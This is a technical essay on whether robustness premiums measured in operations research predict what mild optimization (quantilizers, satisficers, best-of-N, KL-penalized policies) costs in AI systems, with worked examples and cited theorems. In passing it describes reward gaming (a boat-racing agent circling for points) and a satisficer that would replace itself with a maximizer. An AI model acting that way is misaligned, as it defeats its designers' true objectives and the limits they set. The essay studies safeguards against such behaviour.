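# Robustness premiums and the cost of deliberately weakened AI optimization: which measured costs carry over

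## Two reasons to accept less than the best predicted result

Robust optimization is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation, that deals with decisions based on uncertain data. A planner who uses it looks for the decision whose worst result, over a stated range of conditions, is as good as possible, and usually accepts a somewhat lower predicted result in return. Mild optimization is a newer idea from AI safety research. It covers any method that makes an AI system deliberately stop short of the highest score it could reach, because the score may leave out something its designers care about. Both practices give up some predicted performance for protection. Operations researchers have measured this loss many times for robust optimization and often found it small. Far fewer measurements exist for mild optimization, so it would be useful to know whether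 the losses measured in robust optimization are any guide to it.

### When the model may be wrong

A planning calculation starts from a nominal model, the planner's best single description of the problem, and treats it as true. For a grid operator, the model might consist of a demand forecast and a running cost for each power station. The nominal optimum is the plan that scores best in that model. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, warn that small changes in the data can leave such a plan far from the best one or make it impossible to carry out.

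Robust optimization swaps the single description for an uncertainty set: the set of models, data values or objectives against which the planner wants protection. If f(x, u) is the value of decision x when the uncertain quantities take the value u, and U is the uncertainty set, the planner solves

$$\max_x \; \min_{u \in U} f(x,u)$$

and so picks the decision whose worst result over the set is best. Constraints get the same treatment: a plan is acceptable only if it respects every limit for every u in U. Nobody has to say how likely each u is, whereas stochastic optimization, the older approach, begins with a probability distribution over the uncertain quantities. Distributionally robust optimization sits somewhere between the two. Its uncertainty set contains probability distributions, so a retailer who half-trusts an estimate of demand can guard against every distribution close to that estimate.

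Enlarging the set adds protection but tends to lower the predicted result. The robustness premium is the value a robust decision gives up, compared with the nominal optimum, when the nominal model is right. Recovery is the opposing quantity, the value a cautious decision wins back because the model or the objective was wrong. Recovery cannot appear within the nominal model, so researchers look for it in out-of-sample performance, which is how well a decision does on data or under conditions not used to choose it.

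Bertsimas and colleagues open their survey with an example that shows both what robustness gives up and what it gains. An investor divides money between cash and ten stock and bond indices, weighing expected return against the chance of a loss. Using 300 monthly returns, they computed portfolios by solving the stochastic problem exactly and by robust approximations with three differently shaped uncertainty sets. When returns followed the historical data exactly, the exact solution necessarily did best, but its largest advantage over two of the robust versions was only around 2–3% in the probability of a loss. The third robust version looked overcautious. They then multiplied every return by a random number between 0.98 and 1.02. At each level of return they tried, some robust portfolio now beat the exact one, and the overcautious version's results had barely changed.

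### When the objective may be wrong

All of this assumes that the planner knows what a good result is. The designers of an AI system often fail to write that down. They give the system a proxy objective, a score that may differ from the true objective, which is what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It maximized its score by going in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, and it did not complete the race. Carey writes the true value of an action as U + I, where U is the score the designers specified and I is what they left implicit. If I is negative, the action carries a hidden loss, which is harm that the action causes and the proxy objective leaves out.

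Hidden losses do not always make maximizing a bad idea. If the proxy is off by at most ε for every action open to the system, maximizing it gives a true value at most 2ε below the best available, since the proxy can overrate the chosen action by ε and underrate the best one by ε. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) derives this bound, but notes that an error bound over tested examples does not cover everything the system could do, and that the error may be much larger for the behaviour that optimization reaches. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with definitions of harm. A measurable stand-in can agree with people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes for the stand-in, which is informally called Goodhart's law.

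Mild optimization is a response to Goodhart's law. The entry *Mild optimization* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a system that is told to paint one car pink, does so, and stops without pursuing tiny improvements in its score. People already limit optimization for ordinary reasons. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) mentions game designers who limit how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing it, and engineers who stop training early so that a model does not overfit its training data.

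The simplest formal version is the satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose score reaches a set threshold. Its weakness is that the threshold rules out bad scores but not extreme ones. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would meet the threshold. Arbital describes another plan that would meet it, in which the satisficer replaces itself with a maximizer.

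Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a more careful version of the same idea. It needs a base distribution over actions, such as those humans would take, that the designers take to be acceptably safe on average. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy objective and draws one at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer, but is confined to actions the base distribution contains. MIRI's *New paper*, its announcement of the proposal, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, with an expected cost at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

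*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, uses a heap of apples to explain why a random draw can be safe. If a large heap holds one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely fine, even though no particular apple is guaranteed to be good. The essay then raises the question of where such a trustworthy distribution would come from. Taylor and colleagues regard finding one as the main problem with quantilizers, because a random action from the whole distribution has to be safe and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job.

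Other methods penalize departure from ordinary behaviour, usually by keeping a system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) close to an earlier policy its designers consider safe. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method meant to stop AI systems gaming their rewards over many steps, criticizes two alternatives, this approach and quantilization. It argues that the distance between two policies may be unrelated to risk, and that it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough".

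If the proxy objective was correct, a mild optimizer will normally have achieved less than a maximizer, with no benefit in return. This shortfall is its correct-objective cost, the counterpart of the robustness premium.

### Why the two prices get compared

The comparison comes up in plans to run capable AI systems inside limits that a computer has verified. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a proof or a quantitative bound that the system meets the specification in that model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the first thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives a sample specification that requires the probability of the AI harming someone who would have escaped harm had it done nothing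 to stay below one in ten thousand.

Such a proof covers only the harms that its specification defines. Ammann observes in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit. If the specification misses some kind of harm, a system that maximizes its score within the verified limits may cause that harm and still pass every check. One proposed remedy is weaker optimization, which keeps those limits in place but has the system push less hard for a high score within them.

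Whether anyone would adopt the remedy depends on how much value it sacrifices. In a 2024 plan, Dalrymple hoped that verified systems would deliver, along the way, more than 5% of the potential value of unconstrained AI, enough to give rival developers a reason to agree to the slower path. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's survey of safety research, predicts that two mild methods, satisficers and quantilizers, would significantly reduce performance, and does not expect their benefits to justify the loss.

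Published robustness premiums in operations research are often small, and two of the uses that Ammann names for verified AI, balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains, are standard subjects in that field. But the premiums may not be a good estimate of how much performance weaker optimization would lose in those uses.

### Ten actions and three agents

A small invented example shows what can go wrong with that reading. An agent can take one of ten actions, each with a probability of one tenth under the base distribution. The nominal model predicts values of 100, 98, 96, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30. The planner also foresees one way the model could fail, a stress in which the first three actions are worth only 60, 95 and 94 while the rest keep their values.

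A maximizer chooses the first action. The robust planner's uncertainty set contains two models, the nominal model and the stress model. Across these models, the actions' worst results are, in order, 60, 95, 94, 90 and lower values after that, so the planner chooses the second action. A 0.3-quantilizer picks one of the first three actions at random, each with probability one third.

In the next case, one action carries a loss of 300 that nobody foresaw. For each agent, the loss falls on the action where it hurts that agent most. The nominal model is otherwise correct.

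| Agent | Model is right | Foreseen stress | Unforeseen harm of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer (first action) | 100 | 60 | −200 |
| Robust planner (second action) | 98 | 95 | −202 |
| 0.3-quantilizer (average over its draw) | 98 | 83 | −2 |

When the model is right, the robust planner's premium and the quantilizer's correct-objective cost are both 2 points. A reader who saw only that column would think the methods sacrifice the same amount and might take them for substitutes.

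Under the foreseen stress, the robust planner scores 35 points more than the maximizer, and the quantilizer scores 23 more. The quantilizer's gain is partly luck, because its rule ignores the stress and two of its three actions happen to withstand it. If the stress had cut all three to 60, the quantilizer would have scored 60, like the maximizer, while the robust planner would have chosen the fourth action and scored 90.

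The ranking reverses in the last column. The robust planner gave up points to guard against a different failure, and it does 2 points worse than the agent with no protection. The quantilizer picks the harmful action in one draw out of three, which lowers its average by 100 points, to −2. Its protection is fairly rough, since it still has a one-in-three chance of a result around −200. A satisficer with a threshold of 95 would accept the same three actions, but its rule does not require it to choose among them at random. If it settled on the first, it would do exactly as badly as the maximizer.

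That column also reflects a choice to give each agent its own worst case. If the harm fell on the first action for every agent, the robust planner would still score 98 and beat the quantilizer by 100 points. If it fell on one of the ten actions at random, all three agents would lose 30 points on average and the maximizer would stay 2 points ahead. The quantilizer's advantage depends on harm falling on the actions a strong optimizer would choose. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect that, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

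The two methods' 2-point losses also have different causes. If the stress had lowered the first action only to 96, the robust planner would have taken that action and lost nothing, while the quantilizer would still have lost 2 points. Raising q from 0.3 to 1 would lower the quantilizer's average to 71.4, a loss of 28.6 points, without affecting the robust planner. The robust planner's loss depends on which failures it has foreseen, while the quantilizer's depends on how quickly predicted values drop below the best. Both methods lose something when the model is right, but a small loss for one is not by itself a reason to expect a small loss for the other.

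### What to ask of a measured cost

Whether a published figure counts as evidence about mild optimization depends on three things. The first is what the researchers compared the cautious decision with. A loss against the nominal optimum is a premium, but a gain over some existing practice may only show that the practice was poor. The second is which error, if any, was present. Without an error, the study can measure a loss but no recovery. With one, the result combines the two. The third is whether that error lay in the uncertainty set. A robust plan that faces the failure it was designed for corresponds to the middle column of the table, while one that faces some other failure may correspond to the last.

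Bertsimas and colleagues compared their robust portfolios with the exact solution, first without error and then with noise of up to 2% in each return, the quantity their uncertainty sets covered. The investor's objective stayed correct throughout, so the exact solution's initial lead of 2–3% is a robustness premium, and the later reversal is recovery from bad data.

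## Theory: when a robust decision earns back its premium

In Bertsimas and colleagues' portfolio example, robust portfolios earned back their premium once the returns became noisy. Whether robust decisions do so in general depends on the kind of error in the nominal model. Some errors make results fall short of the model's prediction without making the decision any worse, so there is no loss for a robust decision to recover.

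### Disappointment and loss

Suppose a planner estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, as well as options that are good.

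*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 blog post, gives a short proof that the option a planner picks will, on average, turn out no better than estimated. The picked option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its true value minus its estimate therefore cannot exceed the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it averages zero or less for the picked one.

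Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, all truly worth zero, whose estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is also the average disappointment, since the chosen option is worth zero. The planner loses nothing by choosing it, because the other two are also worth zero. When the true values differ, the disappointment shrinks and the choice starts to matter. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which fixes a simulation error in the original figures, gives an average disappointment of 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1, with the planner picking the best option 73% of the time. When they differ by 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

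Recovery depends on how much more true value the planner could have had by applying a better rule to the same information. A planner can remove the disappointment without reducing this loss. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes one way to do this, by choosing an option with one set of estimates and forecasting its result with an independent second set. The forecast is then right on average, but the planner still picks the same option.

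### When caution changes the choice

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes the values such options usually have. Suppose the true values come independently from a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate v_i of option i has an independent normal error with variance σ_i². The corrected value is then

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(v_i - m)$$

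The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the correction, which statisticians call shrinkage, pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and it pulls harder on noisier estimates.

If all the errors have the same variance, every estimate moves towards the mean by the same fraction, so the order of the options doesn't change. The option with the highest estimate is still the best pick, and a planner who takes a different one to be safe loses value without recovering any of it.

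When estimates have unequal errors, correcting them can change how the options rank. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Option A has an estimate of 12 with an error standard deviation of 10, and option B has an estimate of 10 with an error standard deviation of 2. A's fraction is 25/125, or 0.2, and B's is 25/29, or about 0.86, so the corrected values are 2.4 and 8.6. A planner who picks B gives up 2 points of predicted value and gains about 6 points of expected true value. Under these assumptions, B is the better option about nine times in ten.

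A robust planner can choose B without a prior. If the uncertainty set lets each value fall one error deviation below its estimate, the worst cases are 2 for A and 8 for B. But the planner has to know that A's estimate is noisier. If the set let both values fall by the same amount, A would still have the better worst case.

Tossing a coin between A and B requires no such knowledge. The toss averages 5.5, which recovers about half of what choosing B would. Its performance depends on where the noise was, as the corrected values show.

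| Estimates with a large error | A | B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2.4 | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Neither | 10.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| B only | 10.3 | 2.0 | 6.2 |

Compared with always taking the higher estimate, the toss gains 3.1 points in the top row and loses 0.9 and 4.2 in the others. A planner who knows that exactly one error is large, but has no prior idea which, can get a hint from the estimates, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be extreme and 12 is further from the prior mean than 10. Bayes' rule puts the chance that A is the noisy one at about 64%, and at those odds the toss beats A by half a point on average. The planner can therefore recover a little in this case without locating the error. But a coin toss never beats the better of its two options on average, so a planner who could do this calculation would pick B.

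Robust planners can also be too cautious. For example, option C might have an estimate of 20 with an error deviation of 10, and option D an estimate of 3 with an error deviation of 1. The corrected values are 4.0 and 2.9, so C is better. A planner who guards against a fall of two deviations subtracts them from each estimate, gets 0 for C and 1 for D, and picks D. That choice gives up 17 points of predicted value and 1.1 points of expected true value.

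Shrinkage can also fail, because it depends on the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that ranking by corrected values never lowers the average true value, but the proof assumes that the prior matches the distribution the true values come from. As a partial remedy, Smith and Winkler suggest shrinking the estimates towards a blend of the prior mean and the average of the estimates. Mudd and colleagues (2025) address a similar difficulty in large online experiments, where the same data are often used both to select a change and to measure its effect. They give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

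### What a robust guarantee covers

Theorists of distributionally robust optimization often offer it as a cure for the optimizer's curse. In *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) use past data to build an uncertainty set that contains the true distribution with a chosen probability, say 95%. With at least that probability, the decision's true expected cost is no higher than the worst expected cost over the set. Someone who has to commit a budget in advance may want such a bound.

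The guarantee limits disappointment, but Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, points out that a valid bound does not imply a better decision, since a planner could make the bound hold trivially by choosing an extremely large uncertainty set. In *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) blend the ordinary objective with the worst-case one and prove that, under mild conditions, some blend predicts the best achievable value correctly on average. This corrects the forecast but, again, may not improve the decision.

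### A little robustness

To find out whether robustness improves the decision, researchers compare the robust decision with the nominal optimum. For this kind of problem, the nominal optimum is the decision of the sample-average optimizer, which maximizes the average reward over n past observations as if they were the true distribution. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, work out what happens when a planner departs slightly from that decision.

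They imagine an opponent who replaces the observed distribution P_n with some other distribution Q in order to make the reward as low as possible. The opponent pays a penalty H that grows with the distance between the two distributions, and a robustness parameter δ controls how cheap the change is. At δ = 0 the opponent can do nothing, and the planner is back to the sample average. If f(x, Y) is the reward from decision x when the outcome is Y, then for small δ

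$$\min_Q\left\{E_Q[f(x,Y)] + \tfrac{1}{\delta}H(Q\,|\,P_n)\right\} \approx E_{P_n}[f(x,Y)] - \frac{\delta}{2\varphi''(1)}\,V_{P_n}[f(x,Y)]$$

where E is the mean, V is the variance and φ″(1) is a positive constant that depends on the penalty. A slightly robust planner is therefore maximizing the average reward minus a charge for variance.

Variance appears in the formula because the opponent lowers the expected reward by moving probability from high-reward outcomes to low-reward ones, which would have no effect if all rewards were equal. The opponent's best reply shifts probability in proportion to each reward's distance from the average. This lowers the expected reward by δ/φ″(1) times the variance. The penalty offsets half of that reduction, and the other half is the variance term in the formula.

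The planner's premium is small because the nominal optimum is at the top of a smooth curve of mean reward, where the curve is flat. A step proportional to δ therefore lowers the mean only by an amount proportional to δ². The variance is usually not at its minimum there, so the same step reduces it by an amount proportional to δ. With unlimited data, the ratio of Gotoh and colleagues' leading terms implies that removing one unit of variance lowers mean reward by δ/(4φ″(1)) units. If δ is 0.1 and φ″(1) is 1, that is 0.025 units, and halving δ halves the loss per unit of variance.

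This argument requires a smooth, strictly concave reward and a decision that the planner can adjust continuously. Constraints can worsen the trade-off, and the mean reward falls at an increasing rate as δ grows. Gotoh and colleagues warn that the usual practice of sizing the uncertainty set by a fixed confidence level, such as 90%, can produce very conservative decisions. Tuning δ only for the best average reward, however, often gives too little protection.

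The protection a planner gets for the premium also depends on the uncertainty set, so two planners with the same nominal model can be protected against different errors. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) extends the expansion to other sets and shows that the extra term measures how fast the expected cost rises under small worst-case errors of the kind the set contains. This term is always a measure of spread. If the planner caps the opponent's distance from the data instead of penalizing it, the term is the standard deviation for one family of distances, and the gap between the highest and lowest possible costs for total variation distance.

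### How the average can improve

Making the sample-average decision slightly more robust lowers mean performance when data are unlimited. It can raise mean performance when data are limited, because the sample-average decision then depends on which sample was drawn.

Suppose decision x has an expected reward of 100 − (x − 50)², and the sample-average decision is 46 or 54 with equal probability. These decisions average to the optimal 50, but each has an expected reward of 84, which is 16 points below the maximum. This shortfall is the Jensen gap. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of scattered points on a concave curve is lower than the curve's height at their average position. The gap is roughly half the curvature of the expected reward times the variance of the decision. More data narrow it because the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size.

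Robustness moves the centre of the decisions and changes how widely they scatter. If the decisions become 46 and 52, the centre is off by 1 but the average reward rises to 90. If they become 44 and 54, the centre is the same but the wider scatter lowers the average reward to 74. A robust decision can also gain by moving to a flatter part of the curve, where scatter reduces the reward less.

It is tempting to assume that caution always steadies a decision. Gotoh and colleagues' 2017 paper has a counterexample with ten observations and a best decision of 1, in which robustness moved the average decision 0.75 further up and raised its variance from 0.1 to 0.8. Their general formula for the average out-of-sample reward, μ_n, allows for either outcome:

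$$\mu_n(\delta) \approx \mu_n(0) + \frac{\rho\,\delta}{2n} - c\,\delta^2$$

The positive constant c reflects the loss from moving off the optimum, and ρ describes how robustness changes the Jensen gap. If ρ is positive, a small enough δ raises the average reward, so the out-of-sample premium is negative. If ρ is negative, any small amount of robustness lowers the average reward.

### When optimism does better

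In *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* (2021), Gotoh, Kim and Lim then ask what a planner should do when ρ is negative. They replace the opponent with a helper who moves probability towards good outcomes, which amounts to a negative δ. They prove that unless ρ is zero, some value of δ beats the sample-average optimizer on average. The winning decision is pessimistic if ρ is positive and optimistic if ρ is negative.

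Their example is a shop that buys stock at 9 per unit, sells it at 10 and gets nothing for unsold stock. Demand is usually a little above 250 units, but one time in ten it falls below that, often by a lot. They simulated 5,000 data sets of 30 observations each. The sample-average decision earned 189 on average, and no robust decision did better. The best optimistic decision earned 193.

A gain of about 2% is modest, and doubling the data leaves only about a quarter of it, because the best δ is proportional to 1/n and the resulting gain to 1/n². The planner must also work out whether δ should be positive or negative. When Gotoh and colleagues estimated the best δ by resampling the data, they got its sign right in 88% of trials with 30 observations but only 49% with 15, which is no better than guessing.

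Optimistic decisions are also more sensitive to model errors than sample-average ones. In the shop example, a planner who wants the highest average and a planner who wants protection should move in opposite directions. The 2% gain is therefore not evidence that robustness makes up for its premium, even though it comes from the same mathematics.

### Lam's impossibility result

Lam proves that in large samples even these small gains become negligible. A one-dimensional case shows why. Let the best decision be x*, and let a decision x fall short of the best result by (x − x*)². The sample-average decision misses x* by Y/√n, where Y is random, symmetric and zero on average. A more cautious method adds a shift of a/√n, and its shortfall is

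$$\frac{(Y+a)^2}{n} = \frac{Y^2 + a^2 + 2aY}{n}$$

The sample-average shortfall is Y²/n. The term a² adds a loss whichever way the shift goes. The term 2aY averages to zero for any given size of Y, so it adds only variability. A shift that shrinks faster than 1/√n makes no difference at the 1/n scale, and one that shrinks more slowly makes the shortfall of larger order than 1/n.

Lam's theorem extends this to many dimensions and to several families of methods, including distributionally robust methods whose uncertainty sets shrink around the data as n grows. In the large-sample limit, none of these methods does better than the sample average under any score whose penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall or faster.

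The theorem is compatible with Gotoh and colleagues' proof that some δ always beats the sample-average decision, because the two results concern different scales. The sample-average shortfall is of order 1/n and the available gain is of order 1/n². For 100 observations, ignoring constants, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. Lam adds that the shift needed to obtain the gain also changes the shortfall by a random amount of order 1/n^1.5, or 0.001 here, which is ten times the gain.

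Lam lists several situations the theorem does not cover. Some methods reliably beat the sample average in small samples, as in certain inventory problems. Penalties that favour simple solutions help when a problem has very many dimensions but only a few matter. If the loss function is not smooth, the sample-average shortfall may decline only as 1/√n, and in certain examples a robust method restores the faster rate. A planner with many related problems can pool their data and shrink the solutions towards a common one, much as the prior shrank A and B.

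The theorem also assumes that past observations come from the same distribution as future conditions. Bertsimas and colleagues broke that assumption when they multiplied every return by a random factor. It also fails for any grid or supply chain whose demand changes after the period the data cover.

### When the premium comes back

For changes of that kind, whether a robust decision recovers its premium depends on how often they happen. Suppose a robust decision gives up p when the nominal model is right and gains r when the foreseen error occurs. It breaks even on average if the error has probability p/(p + r). In the earlier example with ten actions, the robust planner gave up 2 points and gained 35 under stress, so the stress would have to occur a little over 5% of the time for the planner to break even. A planner who expects it 1% of the time loses on average by being robust, but may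 still want the protection.

A robust decision therefore does not always earn back its premium. In a smooth problem, theory gives good reason to expect that a little robustness will carry a small premium and make the result less sensitive to the errors included in the uncertainty set, but it does not guarantee a higher average. Gotoh and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that a robust decision may beat the nominal one out of sample, but that this is not guaranteed and the margin is likely to be small. Larger recoveries require information that the nominal model left out, such as which estimates are unreliable or which conditions are likely to change.

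The results on sample averages also assume that the reward function f is correct and that all the error is in the distribution of outcomes. The example of A and B is more general, because an estimate can be too high whether the error is in f or in the distribution. A proxy objective that overrates an action affects the ranking in the same way as a large error in A's estimate. But the planner who chose B knew the typical size of both errors, and nobody knows that for a harm they have not thought of.

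## Theory: what mild optimization costs when the objective is right

Designers might use a quantilizer to guard against harms that nobody has thought of, but it scores lower than a maximizer on every problem, including those where the proxy objective is exactly right. The size of the gap depends on q and the base distribution.

### A random draw from the top

Let s(u) be the score that exceeds a fraction u of the base distribution, so that the top tenth begins at s(0.9). A q-quantilizer's average score is the mean of s(u) over the top fraction q. Its correct-objective cost is

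$$C(q) = s_{\max} - \frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} s(u)\,du$$

where s_max is the best score that any available action can reach.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q then lies between 1 − q and 1 and averages 1 − q/2, so a q-quantilizer loses an average of q/2 relative to the maximum score. That loss is 0.05 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 0.005 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

These losses are small because one in a hundred actions scores within 1% of the best. When a score is the sum of many small independent contributions, its distribution is usually closer to a normal curve, and excellent actions are much rarer. A normal curve has no highest value, so the table below uses the best of a million independent draws as the maximizer's result, which averages about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

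| q | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.5 |

The 0.01-quantilizer gets a little over half of the maximizer's improvement over the base distribution. Each tenfold cut in q adds less than the one before. Going from 10% to 1% adds 0.91 standard deviations, and going from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.70.

Whether a loss of 2.2 standard deviations is large depends on the problem. If base actions average 100 with a standard deviation of 1, the 0.01-quantilizer scores 102.7 against the maximizer's 104.9, a loss of about 2%. If the standard deviation is 10, it scores 126.7 against 148.6, a loss of about 15%. A robustness premium expressed as a percentage of a total can likewise look small because most of the total doesn't depend on the decision.

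Mild optimization loses more if the best action lies outside the base distribution. For example, if that action scores 10 points more than anything humans would ever try, reducing q can't recover those 10 points.

### When good actions are rare

In the earlier example with ten actions, the robust planner and the 0.3-quantilizer each lost 2 points when the model was right. Suppose the actions keep their values, but the base distribution now gives each of the three best actions a probability of 1% and splits the remaining 97% equally among the other seven. The quantilizer then has to fill most of its 30% with actions worth 90 and 80, so its average falls to 86.4, a loss of 13.6 points. The robust planner still loses 2 because its calculation doesn't use a base distribution.

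The gap can be much wider in problems with many decisions. In smooth problems, robustness premiums tend to be small because value is nearly flat around the optimum. A quantilizer benefits from that flatness only if its draws land near the optimum. Suppose a plan consists of d adjustable quantities, its value is 1 minus the squared distance from the best plan, and the base distribution covers all plans within a distance of 1 evenly. The best fraction q of plans fills a ball of radius q^(1/d) around the optimum, and the average loss inside that ball is

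$$\frac{d}{d+2}\,q^{2/d}$$

A robust planner who moves a distance of 0.1 from the optimum loses 0.01, whatever d is.

| Adjustable quantities | Loss of a 0.01-quantilizer | Loss of the robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

With 100 quantities, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so even most of the best 1% of plans are far from the optimum. A draw from the whole base distribution loses 0.98 on average, and the quantilizer improves on that by less than a tenth.

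Assuming an even spread is harsh, because experienced planners would put more of their plans near the optimum and the quantilizer would then lose less value. But nobody can use a robustness premium to calculate how much less. That would take a count of near-optimal plans, weighted by how likely people are to propose them.

### Best-of-N sampling

A quantilizer gives up some score in return for a cap on the probability of each action. As Carey notes, it picks no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Among all rules that respect this cap, the quantilizer loses the least score when the objective is correct, because it raises the probability of the best actions to the limit before it gives any to the next best.

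Developers of language models more often use best-of-N sampling, in which they draw N answers from a model, score them all and keep the top one. An answer can be kept only if one of the N draws produces it, so best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of N draws averages N/(N + 1), so the loss is 1/(N + 1), compared with 1/(2N) for the quantilizer. With N = 10, the losses are 0.091 and 0.05. Best-of-N does worse because about 35% of the time none of its ten draws falls in the top tenth. The difference matters less with normal scores. The best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.76 for the quantilizer. With N = 1,000, the averages are 3.24 and 3.37.

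The comparison shifts in best-of-N's favor under another common measure of departure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's new probability to its base probability, taken over the actions the system now takes. A quantilizer raises the probability of every action in its top fraction by the full factor of 1/q, so its divergence is log(1/q). Best-of-N reaches its cap only for the very best actions, so it diverges less than a quantilizer with the same cap. With N = 10 and evenly spread scores, best-of-N has a divergence of 1.40 and loses 0.091. A quantilizer with that divergence has a q of about 0.25 and loses 0.12. The best possible rule at that divergence loses 0.090, so best-of-N is almost optimal.

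Researchers have found similar results with less artificial scores. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares methods by win rate, the chance that a new answer beats one from the base model, and finds best-of-N close to the optimum in its examples. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, computed the highest possible reward at each divergence for two tasks, making answers safer and writing summaries. Best-of-N came close to that limit in both. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods, reached substantially lower reward at the same divergence.

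The result does not hold for every distribution of scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots an example in which best-of-N stays well below the optimum until N reaches about 50.

### Penalizing departure

The rule with the highest average score at a given divergence is one that charges for divergence directly. If r is the score, π the system's distribution over actions and π₀ the base distribution, it chooses π to maximize

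$$E_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where λ, the temperature, sets the price of departure. The solution multiplies each action's base probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

When π₀ gives equal probability to N options, the loss is at most λ log N. Putting all the probability on the best option gives a divergence of log N, so the penalized score of that choice is the maximum minus λ log N. The rule's penalized score is at least as high, and its average score before the penalty is no lower than its penalized score. With 1,000 options and λ = 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.069.

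*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives the general form of this bound as the temperature λ times the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the best action probability p, the bound is λ log(1/p). The bound therefore rises slowly as the best action becomes rarer, and is only twice as high for a one-in-a-million action as for a one-in-a-thousand action.

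The actual loss can be far below the bound. Müller and Cayci prove that it shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, at a rate that depends on the problem. Suppose one base action in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the rule picks the good action about 2% of the time and loses 0.98. At 0.05, it picks the good action 99.8% of the time and loses 0.002, although the bound is 0.69. A 0.01-quantilizer would pick that action once in 10,000 draws. But the penalized rule achieves its low loss by making one action nearly a million times more likely, so hardly any of the penalty's intended restraint remains.

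Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the rule's average gain over the base distribution equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. They also rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base distribution, so designers can estimate it before training from scored base-model samples. The score lost when the objective is correct is harder to estimate because it also depends on the best available score, which the samples will probably miss if good actions are rare.

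### What happens over many steps

Most uses of AI covered here involve a long series of decisions, and small losses at each one add up. *InFlow* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated reservoir whose operator chooses each week among N possible water releases, with a penalty of the kind just described. If a loss one week later counts for δ times as much, the total loss is at most λ log N / (1 − δ). At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is about 1,040 times the weekly bound of λ log N. The value at stake adds up in the same way, though, so the bound need not grow as a share of the total.

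The reservoir model also contains a robust calculation based on the same divergence, in which an opponent like the one in Gotoh and colleagues' formula distorts the inflow forecast. One parameter controls how randomly the operator chooses a release, and another controls how far the opponent can distort the forecast. Either can be close to zero while the other is large. Affognon and colleagues use the random choice only as a computing aid and lower its temperature towards zero, so the premium they measure for the robust calculation doesn't include the loss from optimizing less hard, which has to be measured separately.

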